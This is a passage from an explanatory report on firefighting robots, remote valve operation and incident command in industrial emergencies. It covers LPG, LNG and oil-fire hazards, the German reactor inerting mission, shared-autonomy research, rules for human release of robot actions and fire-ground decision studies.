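Water cools an LPG sphere well but is dangerous on a pool of LNG. A kilogram of water at 15 °C releases about 400 kilojoules as it cools and freezes, and boiling a kilogram of LNG takes about 510. Each kilogram of water that freezes in the pool therefore boils off roughly 0.8 kilograms of LNG. If the RS3 sprayed its full flow into a large pool and all the water froze, it would add about 120 kilograms of vapour a second. Crews try to keep water out of the pool and use it to cool the surroundings or disperse vapour. High-expansion foam, a thick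 blanket of large bubbles, can shield the liquid from the flame's heat.

Water creates a different danger in hot oil because it is denser than most oils, so it sinks and then boils. Each litre becomes about 1,700 litres of steam, which can froth the oil over the rim of a tank or throw it out burning. In the worst form, a boilover, a hot layer slowly sinks through the tank during a long crude-oil fire until it reaches the water that usually lies at the bottom. This water flashes into steam and can throw burning oil over a wide area. Water from a badly aimed cannon adds to the water at the bottom.

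Foam floats on oil and shuts out the air, but heat destroys it, so crews have to apply it faster than it breaks down. A common planning figure is 6.5 litres of foam solution a minute for every square metre of burning surface. The table shows the largest tank that each cannon could cover at that rate if all its foam landed in the tank.

| Cannon | Maximum flow, litres a minute | Reach | Widest tank it could cover |
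|---|---|---|---|
| Thermite RS3 | 9,500 | 90 m | 43 m |
| Scrum Force | 4,000 | 70 m | 28 m |
| DEEP Robotics | 2,400 | 60 m | 22 m |

Large crude-oil tanks can be 80 metres across, and a tank that size would need four RS3s. Crews commonly plan to keep the foam flowing for about an hour. In that time, one RS3 spraying a 3 percent solution would use around 17,000 litres of concentrate, which people have to bring to the site and connect. Starting with too little foam is worse than waiting, because the fire destroys the foam and the crew wastes its supply.

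Operators need the most restraint with a burning gas jet, because putting out the flame while the leak continues lets unburnt gas build up. If a cannon puts out a propane jet leaking 10 kilograms a second, 600 kilograms of unburnt gas escape in the next minute. Diluted evenly to 2 percent, the lowest concentration that burns, this gas would fill 16,000 cubic metres, enough to cover a football pitch to a depth of two metres. A strong water jet meant only to cool the tank behind the flame can put the flame out by accident, so the operator should know whether the leak is isolated before aiming anywhere near it.

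Widemount Dynamics presented a firefighting robot at the CES technology show in 2026. Tomorrow's World Today's *CES 2026* relays the claim that the robot's software determines what is burning, selects the most effective way to extinguish it and adjusts the spray as the flames shift. Even if the software always identifies propane correctly, the safe action depends on the state of the valve, which is not visible in the flame. The robot would need a reliable signal from the plant about the valve, or an instruction from someone who has that signal.

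Even the right agent can have unwanted effects. At Garden Grove, the incident commander believed that water was slowing the reaction in the overheating tank. But New Santa Ana's *Latest updates on the Garden Grove chemical tank emergency* reports that the water also covered the tank's gauge. The drone could measure only the outside of the tank, so the hopeful temperature reports were not corrected until a crew went in.

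### Whether to attack

LAFD mostly uses the RS3 when it has already decided to keep people out. On the vehicle's first day, commanders ordered firefighters out of a burning commercial building after three hours, and the RS3 then pushed through the doors. The department assigned it to 39 fires in about its first three years. Captain Richard Diede told Petrillo that most were defensive operations at commercial buildings, often with the fire buried deep under debris.

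The later cases are similar. In December 2025, LAFD announced that the RS3 would enter a damaged building to extinguish fire in areas unsafe for firefighters (Lantz, *UPDATE Structure Fire 12/04/2025 INC#0380*, 2025). In January 2026, a robot fought a fire 47 metres inside a culvert (Firehouse, *Robot Helps LAFD Extinguish Debris Fire in Tunnel*, 2026). That June, the department used a robot to assess the interior of a warehouse during a fire (Random Lengths News, *Officials Provide Update on Progress to Control Warehouse Fire*, 2026).

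Diede's own *Firefighting Robots* (Firehouse, October 2026) explains that LAFD sees the greatest value in removing crews from exposures they might not survive while still suppressing the fire. The record supports this safety claim reasonably well, but it does not show that the vehicle puts fires out faster than a crew, or better than an ordinary water cannon that firefighters set up and leave running. These fires were also not much like a flame against a pressurised tank.

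FireRescue1 credits a half-tonne robot called Colossus with suppressing the flames at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in 2019, after commanders decided to withdraw firefighters. Korendiy, Kachur and colleagues (2025), in *The State of the Art in Ground Robotic Complexes*, report that the robot worked for nearly ten hours. They call firefighting robots a proven technology and a mobile successor to fixed automatic sprinklers.

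That comparison leaves out response time. A fixed spray can start within seconds of detection, whereas LAFD tows the RS3 to the fire on a trailer. At Albert City, the propane tank exploded about eight minutes after the first crew arrived, so a vehicle arriving after that would have been too late to prevent the explosion. A plant that relies on a remote-controlled vehicle for such fires has to keep it on site, with trained operators on every shift.

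Even in slower emergencies, crews may enter the danger zone before a remote-controlled vehicle arrives. At Garden Grove, they went in on the night of Friday 22 May, taking the first and perhaps greatest risk. A Navy team arrived the next day with a Thermite RS1, a smaller relative of the RS3, and sent it in on 24 May, according to Smith (2026), in *Navy Region Southwest Team Supports Civilian First Responders*. It stayed inside until 27 May, taking air samples, mapping the area by laser and helping with decontamination and remote fire suppression. No crew could have stayed there continuously for three days.

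### Losing the vehicle

"I can afford to lose one of these wonderful machines," said Ralph Terrazas, then LAFD's chief, in Power Systems Design's *Taking a Survey of Firefighting Robotics*, but he could not afford to lose a firefighter. The comparison is hard to dispute, though the vehicle's price may be the smallest part of the loss. A stalled RS3, 1.65 metres wide with heavy hoses lying behind it, could block the only road to a valve. To move it, a commander might then have to send people into the area the machine was supposed to keep them out of.

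Some of this risk depends on where the operator parks the vehicle. A vehicle with a cannon that reaches 70 metres can often stay clear of junctions and narrow passages, and a second access route limits the harm if the vehicle stalls. Designers can also fit a towing point and a brake release that another machine can reach.

An unlit gas leak is more dangerous, because the vehicle itself can set off an explosion. A spark of about 0.25 millijoules can ignite propane mixed with air in the right proportion, and a one-kilowatt motor draws that much energy in a quarter of a microsecond. A diesel engine can ignite gas with its hot exhaust, and it can race out of control if it draws in gas with its air. US investigators concluded that an idling diesel pickup truck probably ignited the vapour cloud in the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, which killed 15 people.

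Engineers have three main ways to stop electrical equipment from igniting gas. Intrinsically safe circuits carry too little energy to ignite it, which works for sensors but not for drive motors. A flameproof casing lets gas explode inside but cools the escaping flame in narrow gaps until it can't ignite the gas outside. A pressurised casing keeps the gas out with clean air. These casings add weight, and a blow from falling debris can ruin the protection. LAFD's published specifications list the RS3's diesel engine but no explosion protection. Explosion protection matters less beside a burning jet than in a drifting gas cloud, but if the flame goes out, the escaping gas forms such a cloud.

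The vehicle also needs a safe default for when it loses its radio link. It should normally stop driving, but whether it should keep spraying depends on the target. It should keep spraying a sphere in a jet fire, because dry steel can fail within minutes, but stop if the water is running into an LNG pool. The operator has to set this default before sending the vehicle in, and change it whenever the cannon gets a new target.

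## Opening valves and handling objects from a distance

A water cannon can cool a tank, but the fire continues until its fuel runs out or something closes the valve that feeds it. Robots operate valves much less often than they scout or spray water. Smith's *Navy team supports first responders in GG incident* mentions no valve work among the jobs of the Navy's robot at Garden Grove. At Fukushima, workers had to go in and open vent valves by hand.

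Manipulation requires more precision than scouting because the robot has to touch equipment. A scouting robot that misjudges its position by five centimetres still returns useful images, but an arm with the same error misses the handle or pushes it sideways. The arm must also follow the handle's arc as it turns, and push hard enough to move a stiff mechanism without breaking it.

### A damaged reactor in Germany, 2024

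In November 2024 a fire damaged a chemical plant in one of Germany's main industrial regions. Two weeks later, responders learned that a damaged chemical reactor contained a highly explosive gas that a shock could set off. The plant stopped production and people kept about 200 metres away, according to Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Field*.

The plan was to fill the reactor with an inerting gas, which dilutes an explosive gas until it can no longer explode. To let the inerting gas in, someone had to turn a valve beside the reactor by at least 45 degrees. But a condensate sensitive to friction and shock might have formed inside, and moving the valve could detonate it.

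A task force of emergency services and robotics specialists chose a Telemax, a remote-controlled tracked robot with an arm. The fire services' other robots were too large and heavy for the building, but people could carry this one up the narrow stairwell. Anyone carrying it would have been well inside the 200-metre radius, and Lichtenfeld and colleagues do not describe this step.

The robot team rehearsed in another building on a similar valve, 1.5 metres above the floor and about a metre away horizontally. The robot could reach it by raising itself on its flippers, the short tracks it uses for climbing, but risked tipping over. The company's locksmith shop therefore made an extension for the arm, with a loop of metal rope at the end. The team marked the tool with yellow tape so it was visible in poor light, and fixed it firmly to the gripper because dropping it could have ignited the gas.

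The loop made the job safer as well as easier. A rigid gripper has to follow the handle's arc exactly, and any deviation pushes the valve sideways. If the arm and gripper together have a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, a deviation of one centimetre produces a sideways force of 100 newtons, about the weight of a full bucket of water. A rope loop shifts and flexes, so the operator only has to pull in roughly the right direction.

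The operators worked from a raised position outside the radius, and two radio repeaters on nearby roofs carried the signal. Using the robot's lights to see, they steered it around debris and metal hanging from the ceiling and reached the valve in about ten minutes. Pipes and rubble hindered the arm, but its extension reached past them and opened the valve.

The local fire brigade had planned to fly a drone inside the building to give the operators a second view, but abandoned the flight because the radio signal did not reach far enough inside. It sent another drone to look at a flowmeter from outside, and the pictures confirmed that the inerting gas was flowing. This was better evidence than the position of the handle, which could not show whether gas was passing through a damaged pipe.

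The reactor did not explode. Lichtenfeld and colleagues conclude that the robot probably helped prevent significant damage. This caution is reasonable, since nobody can know what would have happened if the gas had been left alone. The corrosive surroundings damaged the robot's seals and tracks, which had to be replaced.

### What people supplied and what software could have added

People made every decision in this mission and controlled the robot's every movement. They devised the plan to inert the reactor, discovered in rehearsal that the robot's arm was too short, and invented a tool to lengthen it. The task force also accepted the risk that turning the valve would detonate the condensate. That risk was easier to accept because the area had been cleared, so an explosion would mainly have destroyed a building and a robot.

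A member of the plant's crisis team watched the robot's pictures with the operators, confirmed that they had found the right reactor and helped them pick out the right valve. Recognition software would have had difficulty with the burnt equipment, and Lichtenfeld and colleagues are considering using photographs from the site to measure how badly such software performs.

Autonomy could have helped most with driving. The team knew where the reactor stood, so a robot with a laser scanner could in principle have driven itself to a point on a map while the operators watched for hazards. Other software could have warned them before the robot tipped or struck something, and depth and thermal cameras would have shown more in the dark than ordinary video.

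The research group from the Technical University of Darmstadt already had much of this equipment in a box of sensors and computers built for the same robot, but the group removed the box for the mission. Two of its members also co-wrote *A Holistic Concept on AI Assistance for Robot-Supported Reconnaissance and Mitigation* (Daun, Bark and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper from the month of the fire on software that helps operators in radiation emergencies.

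The main reason was communication. The box needed Wi-Fi, which the team could not set up over that distance in the time available. This was partly because nobody could enter the building and its steel-reinforced brick walls weakened the signal. The manufacturer's radio could cover the distance but carried little data and did not accept outside equipment. The box was also not sealed against acid and water. Lichtenfeld and colleagues add that research software is often less reliable than commercial software, which matters when a fault could damage the site.

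The team's reasons for not using autonomous software were therefore practical, and better engineering could remove them. Lichtenfeld and colleagues suggest cheap, disposable sensor modules, which could at least record a map when the radio link is too weak to send one. Still, two weeks after the fire, the software would mostly have made a ten-minute drive shorter and safer. It would not have helped the team recognize that the reactor needed to be inerted or that a dropped tool could blow it up.

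### A nuclear exercise in Karlsruhe

In the German mission, experienced operators had one simple movement to make. Longer tasks show more of what teleoperation requires. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day exercise run by Kerntechnische Hilfsdienst (KHG), Germany's nuclear emergency organisation. KHG's robots have no autonomous functions, and one operator controls each robot.

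Some of the robotics researchers who wrote the report took part as trainees. They also drove a Telemax, while a smaller robot followed with a camera to give them an outside view. In a warm-up, they stacked six small wooden pieces into a slide and let a tiny steel ball run down it.

The main task was to remove a radioactive object from a closed room. The operator caught the door handle with a loop of steel wire on the robot's arm, then had to move the arm and reverse the robot at the same time to pull the door open. After climbing a steep ramp at the threshold, the robot had to take the lid off a shielded container, pick up the object, which was the size of an AA battery, put it inside and close the lid. Then it had to leave and shut the door behind it.

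Three operators carried out the mission three times, taking about 65 minutes on average. Two of the three trainees needed help. A safety spotter standing near the robot had to talk the operator through getting it out of the doorway. In a real accident, that spot might be too radioactive for a person, so a run that succeeded with this help might have ended with the robot stuck.

The exercise is more useful for showing what made the task difficult than for estimating how often KHG's professionals would succeed, because it involved only three newly trained operators. The trainees had a narrow and delayed view, and had to work out what was happening while controlling an arm with six joints. As they tired, they made more unnecessary movements. Chiou and colleagues conclude that the main limit on performance was the demand on the operator's attention.

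The researchers recommend variable autonomy, in which the robot takes over some tasks, such as a stretch of driving or a grasp. KHG's professional operators said they wanted autonomy introduced gradually. The exercise did not test variable autonomy, however, so it provides evidence of the problem but not of whether this solution works.

At the Achema trade fair in Frankfurt in June 2024, five teams competed at tasks from an industrial plant using remote-controlled robots. They could not see the robots directly and steered them using camera and sensor data (idw, 2024). According to the trade magazine CHEManager, such tasks suit robots because they are dangerous but too complex to automate easily.

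### Software that shares the controls

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested a form of variable autonomy on valves. In *SPIRIT*, Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026) mounted a robot arm on a platform that hangs from a cable and steadies itself with propellers. The operator holds a second arm, which transmits their movements and lets them feel forces from the robot's side. A headset shows the scene in three dimensions.

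Software finds the valve by matching what the robot's depth sensor measures with a three-dimensional model of the plant. It then pulls the arm gently towards the valve. The total force on the arm is

F = α · F_person + (1 − α) · F_software

where α is the person's share of control. When the software is confident of the valve's position, α is one half. Suppose the operator pushes right with 10 newtons and the software pushes left with 6. The arm then receives a push of 2 newtons to the right. If the software's uncertainty rises above a set limit, α becomes 1, and the arm receives the operator's full 10 newtons.

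Lee and colleagues asked fifteen people with little or no experience of remote control to use a robot arm to grasp a valve they could not see directly. They first compared ways of controlling the arm. They then deliberately disrupted the software's perception and compared a system that kept pulling with one that detected the problem and returned control to the operator.

| Control of the arm | Grasped the valve | Average time |
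|---|---|---|
| Person alone, with ordinary video | 13 of 15 | 160 seconds |
| Person alone, with force feedback and headset | 14 of 15 | 149 seconds |
| Person and software together | 15 of 15 | 62 seconds |
| Perception fails, software keeps pulling | 6 of 15 | 335 seconds |
| Perception fails, software hands back control | 15 of 15 | 78 seconds |

The success rates in the first three rows differ by only two people, so they are weak evidence of reliability. Even fifteen successes out of fifteen are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in five. The time saved is more convincing, and participants also rated the shared mode as less work.

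The results with failed perception support handing control back, although the comparison was partly artificial. Lee and colleagues imitated bad guidance by shaking the guiding force ten times a second, to avoid breaking the robot. A person can feel shaking at once, but a steady pull towards the wrong place might be harder to notice and could drive the arm into a pipe.

The method also depends on the software detecting its own errors. Lee and colleagues set the uncertainty limit using data from normal conditions and tested the system on random noise. A fire-damaged plant presents a different problem, because its pipes may no longer match the model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the system still needs testing outdoors and on naturally occurring failures. The system also falls back on remote control, so it can't finish a job that is impossible to do remotely.

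### Turning the valve by feel

Once a gripper holds a valve, the robot has to turn about the same axis as the valve. If the two axes are at an angle, each turn bends the gripper against the valve. Cameras can estimate the angle, but an arm often blocks its own view. Kumar, Turlapati and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Valve Turning*, use the bending itself to correct the error. While the gripper turns, their software keeps changing the direction of its axis, z, according to

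dz/dt = −β · (τ × z)

Here τ is the sideways torque between gripper and valve, and β sets how strongly the robot responds. The cross product, ×, makes the axis tilt in the direction that relieves the torque. With the value of β used in the experiment, a sideways torque of 0.1 newton-metres tilts the gripper by about one degree a second. As the axes come into line, the torque fades and the correction stops. The software has roughly the same effect for a rigid gripper as the metal rope had at the German plant.

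Kumar and colleagues tested this on a laboratory arm in 18 cases, with starting alignment errors of up to 15 degrees. Each test took about 47 seconds, and the median remaining error was never more than 2.5 degrees. They measured alignment and did not report a success rate for opening valves. The valve was 3D-printed and had a torque sensor underneath it. Valves at real plants have no such sensor, so the robot would have to measure the torque in its own wrist. The mathematical model also assumes that the valve turns freely, but an old or burnt valve may have seized.

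A whole job is harder than a single step because each step can fail. Suppose a robot has to drive to a valve, identify it, grasp it and turn it, and succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes the job only 81 percent of the time. An operator who corrects nine out of ten failed steps would raise that to 98 percent.

The first of those figures is close to the completion rate of a wheeled robot in ordinary buildings, where the doors had not been through a fire. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites long-term tests by Schulze and colleagues, whose robot opened doors and rode lifts in an elderly-care home and a university building. It completed 89 percent of 79 runs at one site and 80 percent of 40 at the other.

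Success rates also depend on what counts as success. *Maintenance automation* (2025) evaluates a robot that has to replace a valve, and counts a run as a failure if a person helps at all. This is suitably strict for a test of autonomy, but the robot attempts each task only five times, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate above 40%.

Whether an operator can correct a failed step also depends on how much damage the failure does. Missing a grasp on a cold water valve delays the work by a minute, but at the German reactor, knocking the valve or dropping the tool could have caused an explosion and ended the mission.

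### A humanoid robot for unstaffed factories

Some developers want to leave the whole response to robots. *SafeGuard ASF* (Canh, Viet and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Strike Robotics, proposes humanoid robots to protect factories where nobody works. The robot would patrol to detect fires, overheating pipes and intruders. It would use a language model to choose among 23 software tools, including one for operating valves remotely. Canh, Viet and colleagues argue that a humanoid robot can use existing stairs and walkways, and could operate valves made for human hands.

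The tests support much less than this. Canh and colleagues list operating valves with the robot's hands and detecting gas leaks as future work. The fires, hot pipes and intruders were simulated. In one example, a simulated valve stuck at 15 percent open instead of 65, and the software reset it through the plant's own remote control. A program in the control room could have done the same without a robot. If the valve had actually seized, remote control might not have worked in either case.

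Canh and colleagues report success in 92 percent of fire scenarios and 88 percent of the others, from 20 trials of each. But 92 percent of 20 is 18.4 and 88 percent is 17.6, so either the number of trials or the percentages must be wrong. This makes it hard to rely on the claim that the system did better than simple rules (89 percent against 76).

The real robot walked around indoors, avoided obstacles, detected people and shook hands with one. This is useful progress because it shows that the robot's walking carried over from simulation to hardware, but it does not show that the robot can respond to an industrial accident.

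The design also raises the question of when software should need human permission to act. The software would start the suppression system immediately for a well-developed fire, but leave the decision about an unknown intruder to human guards. Starting suppression at once seems sensible if the factory is empty, but a system that looks for intruders presumably allows for people being in the building. Some suppression systems flood a room with carbon dioxide, which can kill anyone inside.

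### Actions that need a person's release

A release is a person's decision, made during the emergency, to let a machine carry out a particular action. Whether an action needs one depends largely on whether someone could undo it before it does harm:

time to notice + time to undo < time to harm

This test applies to an action's effects as well as the movement itself. Almost any valve can in principle be turned back, but that does not repair damage already done. In June 2025, valves opened by mistake let flammable gas flow back into a furnace at a Shell plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) reports the US Chemical Safety Board's finding that the gas exploded and caused $95 million in damage.

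If a robot opens the wrong drain on a propane tank, the operator might need a minute to notice and another to close it. In a wind of 2 metres a second, the gas would reach a road 200 metres away in 100 seconds, so the action fails the test by 20 seconds. It would fail by far more if ice stopped the valve from closing, as happened at Feyzin. At the German reactor, harm could have been immediate, because the first movement of the valve might have detonated the condensate.

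When an action fails this test, a supervisor with a stop button offers little protection. A person has to be in the loop before the movement starts, even if the machine then performs it better than a person could. Software that limits the force on a handle may well turn it more smoothly than a tired operator. But sensing at the grip doesn't show whether the last firefighter has left the area, whether the inerting gas is connected, or whether this is the right valve. A system like DLR's could report full confidence in a valve's position even if it is the wrong valve.

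Asking for a release takes time, and waiting has its own risk. If turning the wrong valve would be about as bad as the accident itself, a check is worthwhile when

e > r · t

Here e is the chance that the check will reveal a serious mistake, r is the chance per minute that the accident will happen anyway, and t is the length of the check in minutes. If the German reactor had a one in ten chance of exploding on any given day, a ten-minute check would add a risk of about 0.07 percent. The check would be worth making if it caught a serious mistake more than once in 1,400 missions. For a burning sphere with a one in thirty chance of bursting each minute, even a one-minute check would have to catch a serious mistake more than once in thirty missions to be worth making.

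Permission to turn a valve should specify which valve, in what direction and how far, and it should expire if conditions change. It must also come before any action that could be dangerous. The robot can take hold of an ordinary valve's handle and then wait for permission to turn it, but at the German reactor, just touching the handle could have caused a shock, so the decision had to come before contact.

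The person who authorizes the valve movement also has to decide what the machine does if the radio fails halfway. A teleoperated arm normally stops. A machine that opens a reactor's inerting gas valve by itself should probably finish the turn, because stopping at 20 degrees might leave the reactor without enough gas and require a second dangerous movement later. On a propane drain, the machine should close the valve again.

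Some actions, such as closing an isolation valve after two gas alarms, can go ahead without someone authorizing them at the time because people approved them beforehand. Irreversible actions can also be approved this way. For example, a bursting disc is a thin plate that breaks at a set pressure and releases a vessel's contents before the vessel fails. Nobody can put the contents back, but engineers worked out in advance where they would go and judged that releasing them was better than letting the vessel burst.

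For example, a robot could have similar standing permission to close a named valve when the pressure downstream collapses. Instruments must be able to measure the trigger reliably, and engineers must have worked out what would happen if the robot acted on a real trigger or a false one. Their analysis assumes that the plant is in a known condition. After a fire has burnt the cables and weakened the pipes, a valve that was previously safe to turn may no longer be safe, and the robot should wait until someone who knows about the damage has approved the movement again.

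## How a commander reads a changing fire and decides

Allowing a robot to turn a valve is one decision within a larger response. The incident commander has to consider it alongside the water supply and the safety of crews and nearby residents, while the fire keeps changing. Drones and sensors give her more facts than earlier commanders had, but she still has to decide which facts matter and what she is prepared to lose.

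### The decisions of command

A commander can attack a fire, defend what it has not yet reached, or withdraw. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 US fire officers about 32 difficult incidents. The officers had an average of 23 years' experience. One had faced a restaurant fire that was spreading through a high-rise. He gave up that building and several others and moved his crews to the alleys, where they had a better chance of stopping the fire. A subordinate wanted to keep fighting the original fire, but the officer thought this would have exposed the whole downtown block. Klein and colleagues observe that commanders may persist too long because they are used to putting fires out.

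Commanders also decide which equipment to risk. During a winter fire at an oil pumping station, burning oil from a ruptured tank crossed a highway and ignited the rim of another tank, which held 96,000 barrels. The commanders kept a $400,000 ladder truck on the road because the rough ground near the tank could have broken an axle or trapped the truck if the oil boiled over. From there, its foam could not cover the far side of the rim. An unmanned vehicle could have gone closer without endangering the two firefighters in the truck's bucket, but the commanders would still have had to consider whether they might need the vehicle later.

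They also refused to send anyone up the ladder on the side of the tank, although one of them had once fought a similar fire that way. Deciding whom to expose means comparing risks to different people. If the only aim is to save as many lives as possible, sending in a search crew is justified when

p · s > n · r

Here p is the chance that someone is alive inside, s is the chance that the crew would save them, n is the number of crew members and r is each member's risk of dying. For four firefighters each facing a 1 in 200 risk, the right side, nr, is 0.02. At a dark factory after midnight, p might be 2 percent and s 50 percent. The left side, ps, is 0.01, so the crew should stay out. If a parent says that a child is in the bedroom, p may be 90 percent, which raises ps to 0.45.

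Commanders at a fire have to judge p, often from small signs, even though they do not do this sum. One officer decided against searching a burning factory because it was late, he saw no lights or cars, and he knew that the insulation gave off highly toxic smoke. A man had been inside but had already escaped, and his car was still near the building.

Evacuating nearby residents can also kill people. Japan's parliamentary investigation linked at least 60 deaths among hospital and care-home patients in March 2011 to the evacuation around Fukushima. At a gas leak, people who leave their homes may walk into a gas cloud that closed windows would have kept out for a while. At the pumping station, a captain had nearby residents leave, including his wife, before he knew whether the fire would reach their homes. Another tank could have ruptured at any minute, and most of the residents had relatives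 or friends to stay with.

Commanders can abandon a failing plan more easily if they know beforehand what success should look like. At a plastics factory, one officer expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the heart of the fire. It did not, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. The operator of a remote-controlled water cannon could use the same test.

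### Recognition-primed decisions

Most of the officers told Klein and colleagues that they had recognised the situation as a familiar type, and that a typical response had come to mind with it. They said they had not compared options at all, although the researchers had expected commanders under time pressure to compare just two instead of many.

Klein and colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making. The commander matches what she sees to a pattern learned from many earlier fires. The pattern suggests an action and what to expect next. If she has time, she imagines carrying the action out. She then adopts, adjusts or rejects it, and considers another option only if she rejects the first.

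The interviews covered 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. The table lists the pumping station fire separately because nobody there had fought one like it before.

| How the officers decided | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and acted | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Devised a new option | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

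Recognition accounted for 87 percent of decisions at the other incidents but only 45 percent at the pumping station. The crews there argued over their options for two days and set aside a third day for planning. Specialists who had dealt with fires of that size eventually arrived and knew immediately what to do, but the work still took days. Bringing the fire under control took a week in all.

Recognition can also warn a commander that something is wrong. One officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect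 of the water did not fit the usual pattern. A robot could have recorded all three, but its software would have needed a model of how they normally relate to detect the mismatch.

The same habit can make a commander miss a better option. Another officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a highway sign. He imagined using a standard harness and rejected it because it might hurt her back. He then considered a strap, looked for another way to use it, and settled on a firefighter's ladder belt, all in less than a minute. The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

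The evidence for the model has limits. The officers described their thoughts from memory, in some cases more than five years after the incident. When an officer could name no alternative, the interviewers sometimes suggested one. The researchers did not formally measure whether different people would classify the same decision the same way, and they studied how the officers decided rather than how well. Klein and colleagues therefore present the model as a hypothesis. The officers made about 78 percent of the decisions in under a minute, but that figure excludes the time they spent understanding the situation, which may be the harder part.

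### Reading a heated gas vessel

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three successive levels: perceiving, understanding and anticipating. In *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, Cohen-Hatton and Honey give the example of a severe fire. A commander at the second level puts water on it, while one at the third level predicts that the water will not stop the fire from spreading and has her crew create a fire break.

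The table applies the levels to an LPG sphere with a jet fire beside it.

| Perceiving | Understanding | Anticipating |
|---|---|---|
| Water runs down most of the sphere, but one patch near the top stays dry and steams | The steel there is well above 100 °C and the spray is not covering it | The patch could lose much of its strength within minutes |
| The roar of the relief valve grows louder | The pressure is probably still rising, and the liquid level is falling | More of the wall will lose the liquid that cools it |
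| The wind turns and the flame leans towards the sphere | More heat is reaching the wall | A spray that was sufficient may no longer be |
| The water jets become shorter | The water pressure is falling | The tops of the spheres may dry out first |

The commander may at least be able to calculate when the water will run out. If the site has 400 cubic metres left and uses 600 an hour, the water will last 40 minutes. If it takes five minutes to reach every crew by radio and six more for them to get clear, she has to order the withdrawal within 29 minutes unless more water arrives. But if a dry patch stays dry after the crew has redirected a jet at it, she should pull everyone back immediately, however much water is left.

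Experienced officers use cues that are hard to put into a table. Klein and colleagues interviewed a chief who had fought a fire at a chemical plant. He had to cool tanks of flammable liquid with water before using foam on the fire, because water would have ruined the foam. He looked for heat waves rising from the tanks and for swelling, listened to the water hitting their sides, and felt the larger tanks with his hand. He said he knew when they were cool enough but "couldn't tell you how to judge it". The foam controlled the fire within 40 minutes.

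No one should get close enough to touch an LPG sphere in a fire. A thermal camera can check its heat from a distance, and a microphone on a robot might replace listening in person if someone knew which sound to listen for. The same chief also missed an explosion risk in the basement next door, where foam and flammable liquid had been draining. A routine gas reading revealed it after some of the crews had already left.

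### Commanders on camera

Later researchers used video instead of relying on memory. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, put head-mounted cameras on 23 incident commanders from six UK fire services and recorded 33 incidents. These ranged from storm damage to a house fire with someone believed to be locked inside. Two researchers, both fire officers, classified what the commanders said and did as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out.

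UK guidance at the time assumed that commanders would assess the situation, make a plan and then act. In 27 of the 33 incidents studied, however, the commander went straight to action after first assessing the situation. An average incident contained about 41 periods of assessment, 17 of action and fewer than six of planning. Commanders seldom showed signs of anticipating how the incident would develop. The pattern was much the same whether or not they were short of time, so urgency alone doesn't explain it.

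Some commanders may have planned without saying so aloud, which the video would not show. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues showed the commanders their own footage within 24 hours and asked about their reasons, but they used the answers mainly to check the classification. They did not judge whether the decisions were good. The video supports Klein's finding that commanders often act without comparing options, but it doesn't show whether they would do better if they planned more.

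Even a sound plan is of limited use to a crew that has not heard it, so Cohen-Hatton and Honey tested an hour of training that taught commanders to ask themselves three questions before acting: Why am I doing this? What do I expect to happen? Are the benefits worth the risks? A comparison group received an hour of standard training. The researchers then counted how often each commander showed signs of anticipation.

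| Test | Commanders | Average signs of anticipation, standard training | With the three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three incidents in virtual reality | 46 | 5.0 | 11.8 |
| The same incidents on a training ground | 10 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| A house set on fire for the test | 24 | 0.9 | 4.9 |

The difference on the training ground could easily be due to chance, because only ten people took part. In all three tests, though, the commanders who had learned the questions stated a plan before acting more often than the others did. They did not respond significantly more slowly to surprises. At the burning house, they took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond, compared with 1.5 for the others. This difference may be due to chance or to a small real delay.

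The training had commanders explain their choices in terms of the three questions, so some of the effect may be that they talked more. Talking more would still help a crew, and it would help a robot operator even more, since the operator may see only what the robot shows. Cohen-Hatton and Honey did not measure whether communication or decisions improved, or whether the effect lasted.

UK fire services adopted related methods anyway. In 2019 they introduced THINCS, a tool for training and for use at incidents, according to Cardiff University's *Improving decision making in the emergency services*. Catherwood (2022), in *Situation awareness and habitual or resting bias*, suggests that firefighters under pressure may fall back on a personal tendency to accept too little information, which makes them more likely to miss a real danger, or too much, which makes them more likely to believe a false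 alarm. Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, examined how firefighters combine rules with deliberation, and call the firefighters' use of discretion paradoxical.

### Fukushima's first days

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi tested commanders for days rather than minutes. After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, Unit 1 depended for cooling on an isolation condenser, a large tank of water above the reactor. Steam from the reactor condenses in pipes that run through the tank, and the water flows back by gravity. The system needs no pump, but its valves have to be open.

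The condenser started automatically. The operators turned it off and on so that the reactor would not cool faster than their procedures allowed. According to the Japanese government's investigation committee, it was off when the tsunami cut the power at about 3.37 p.m. The protective logic treated the loss of power as a possible pipe break and sent a signal to close the condenser's valves. The control room went dark, and the operators could not see which valves were open.

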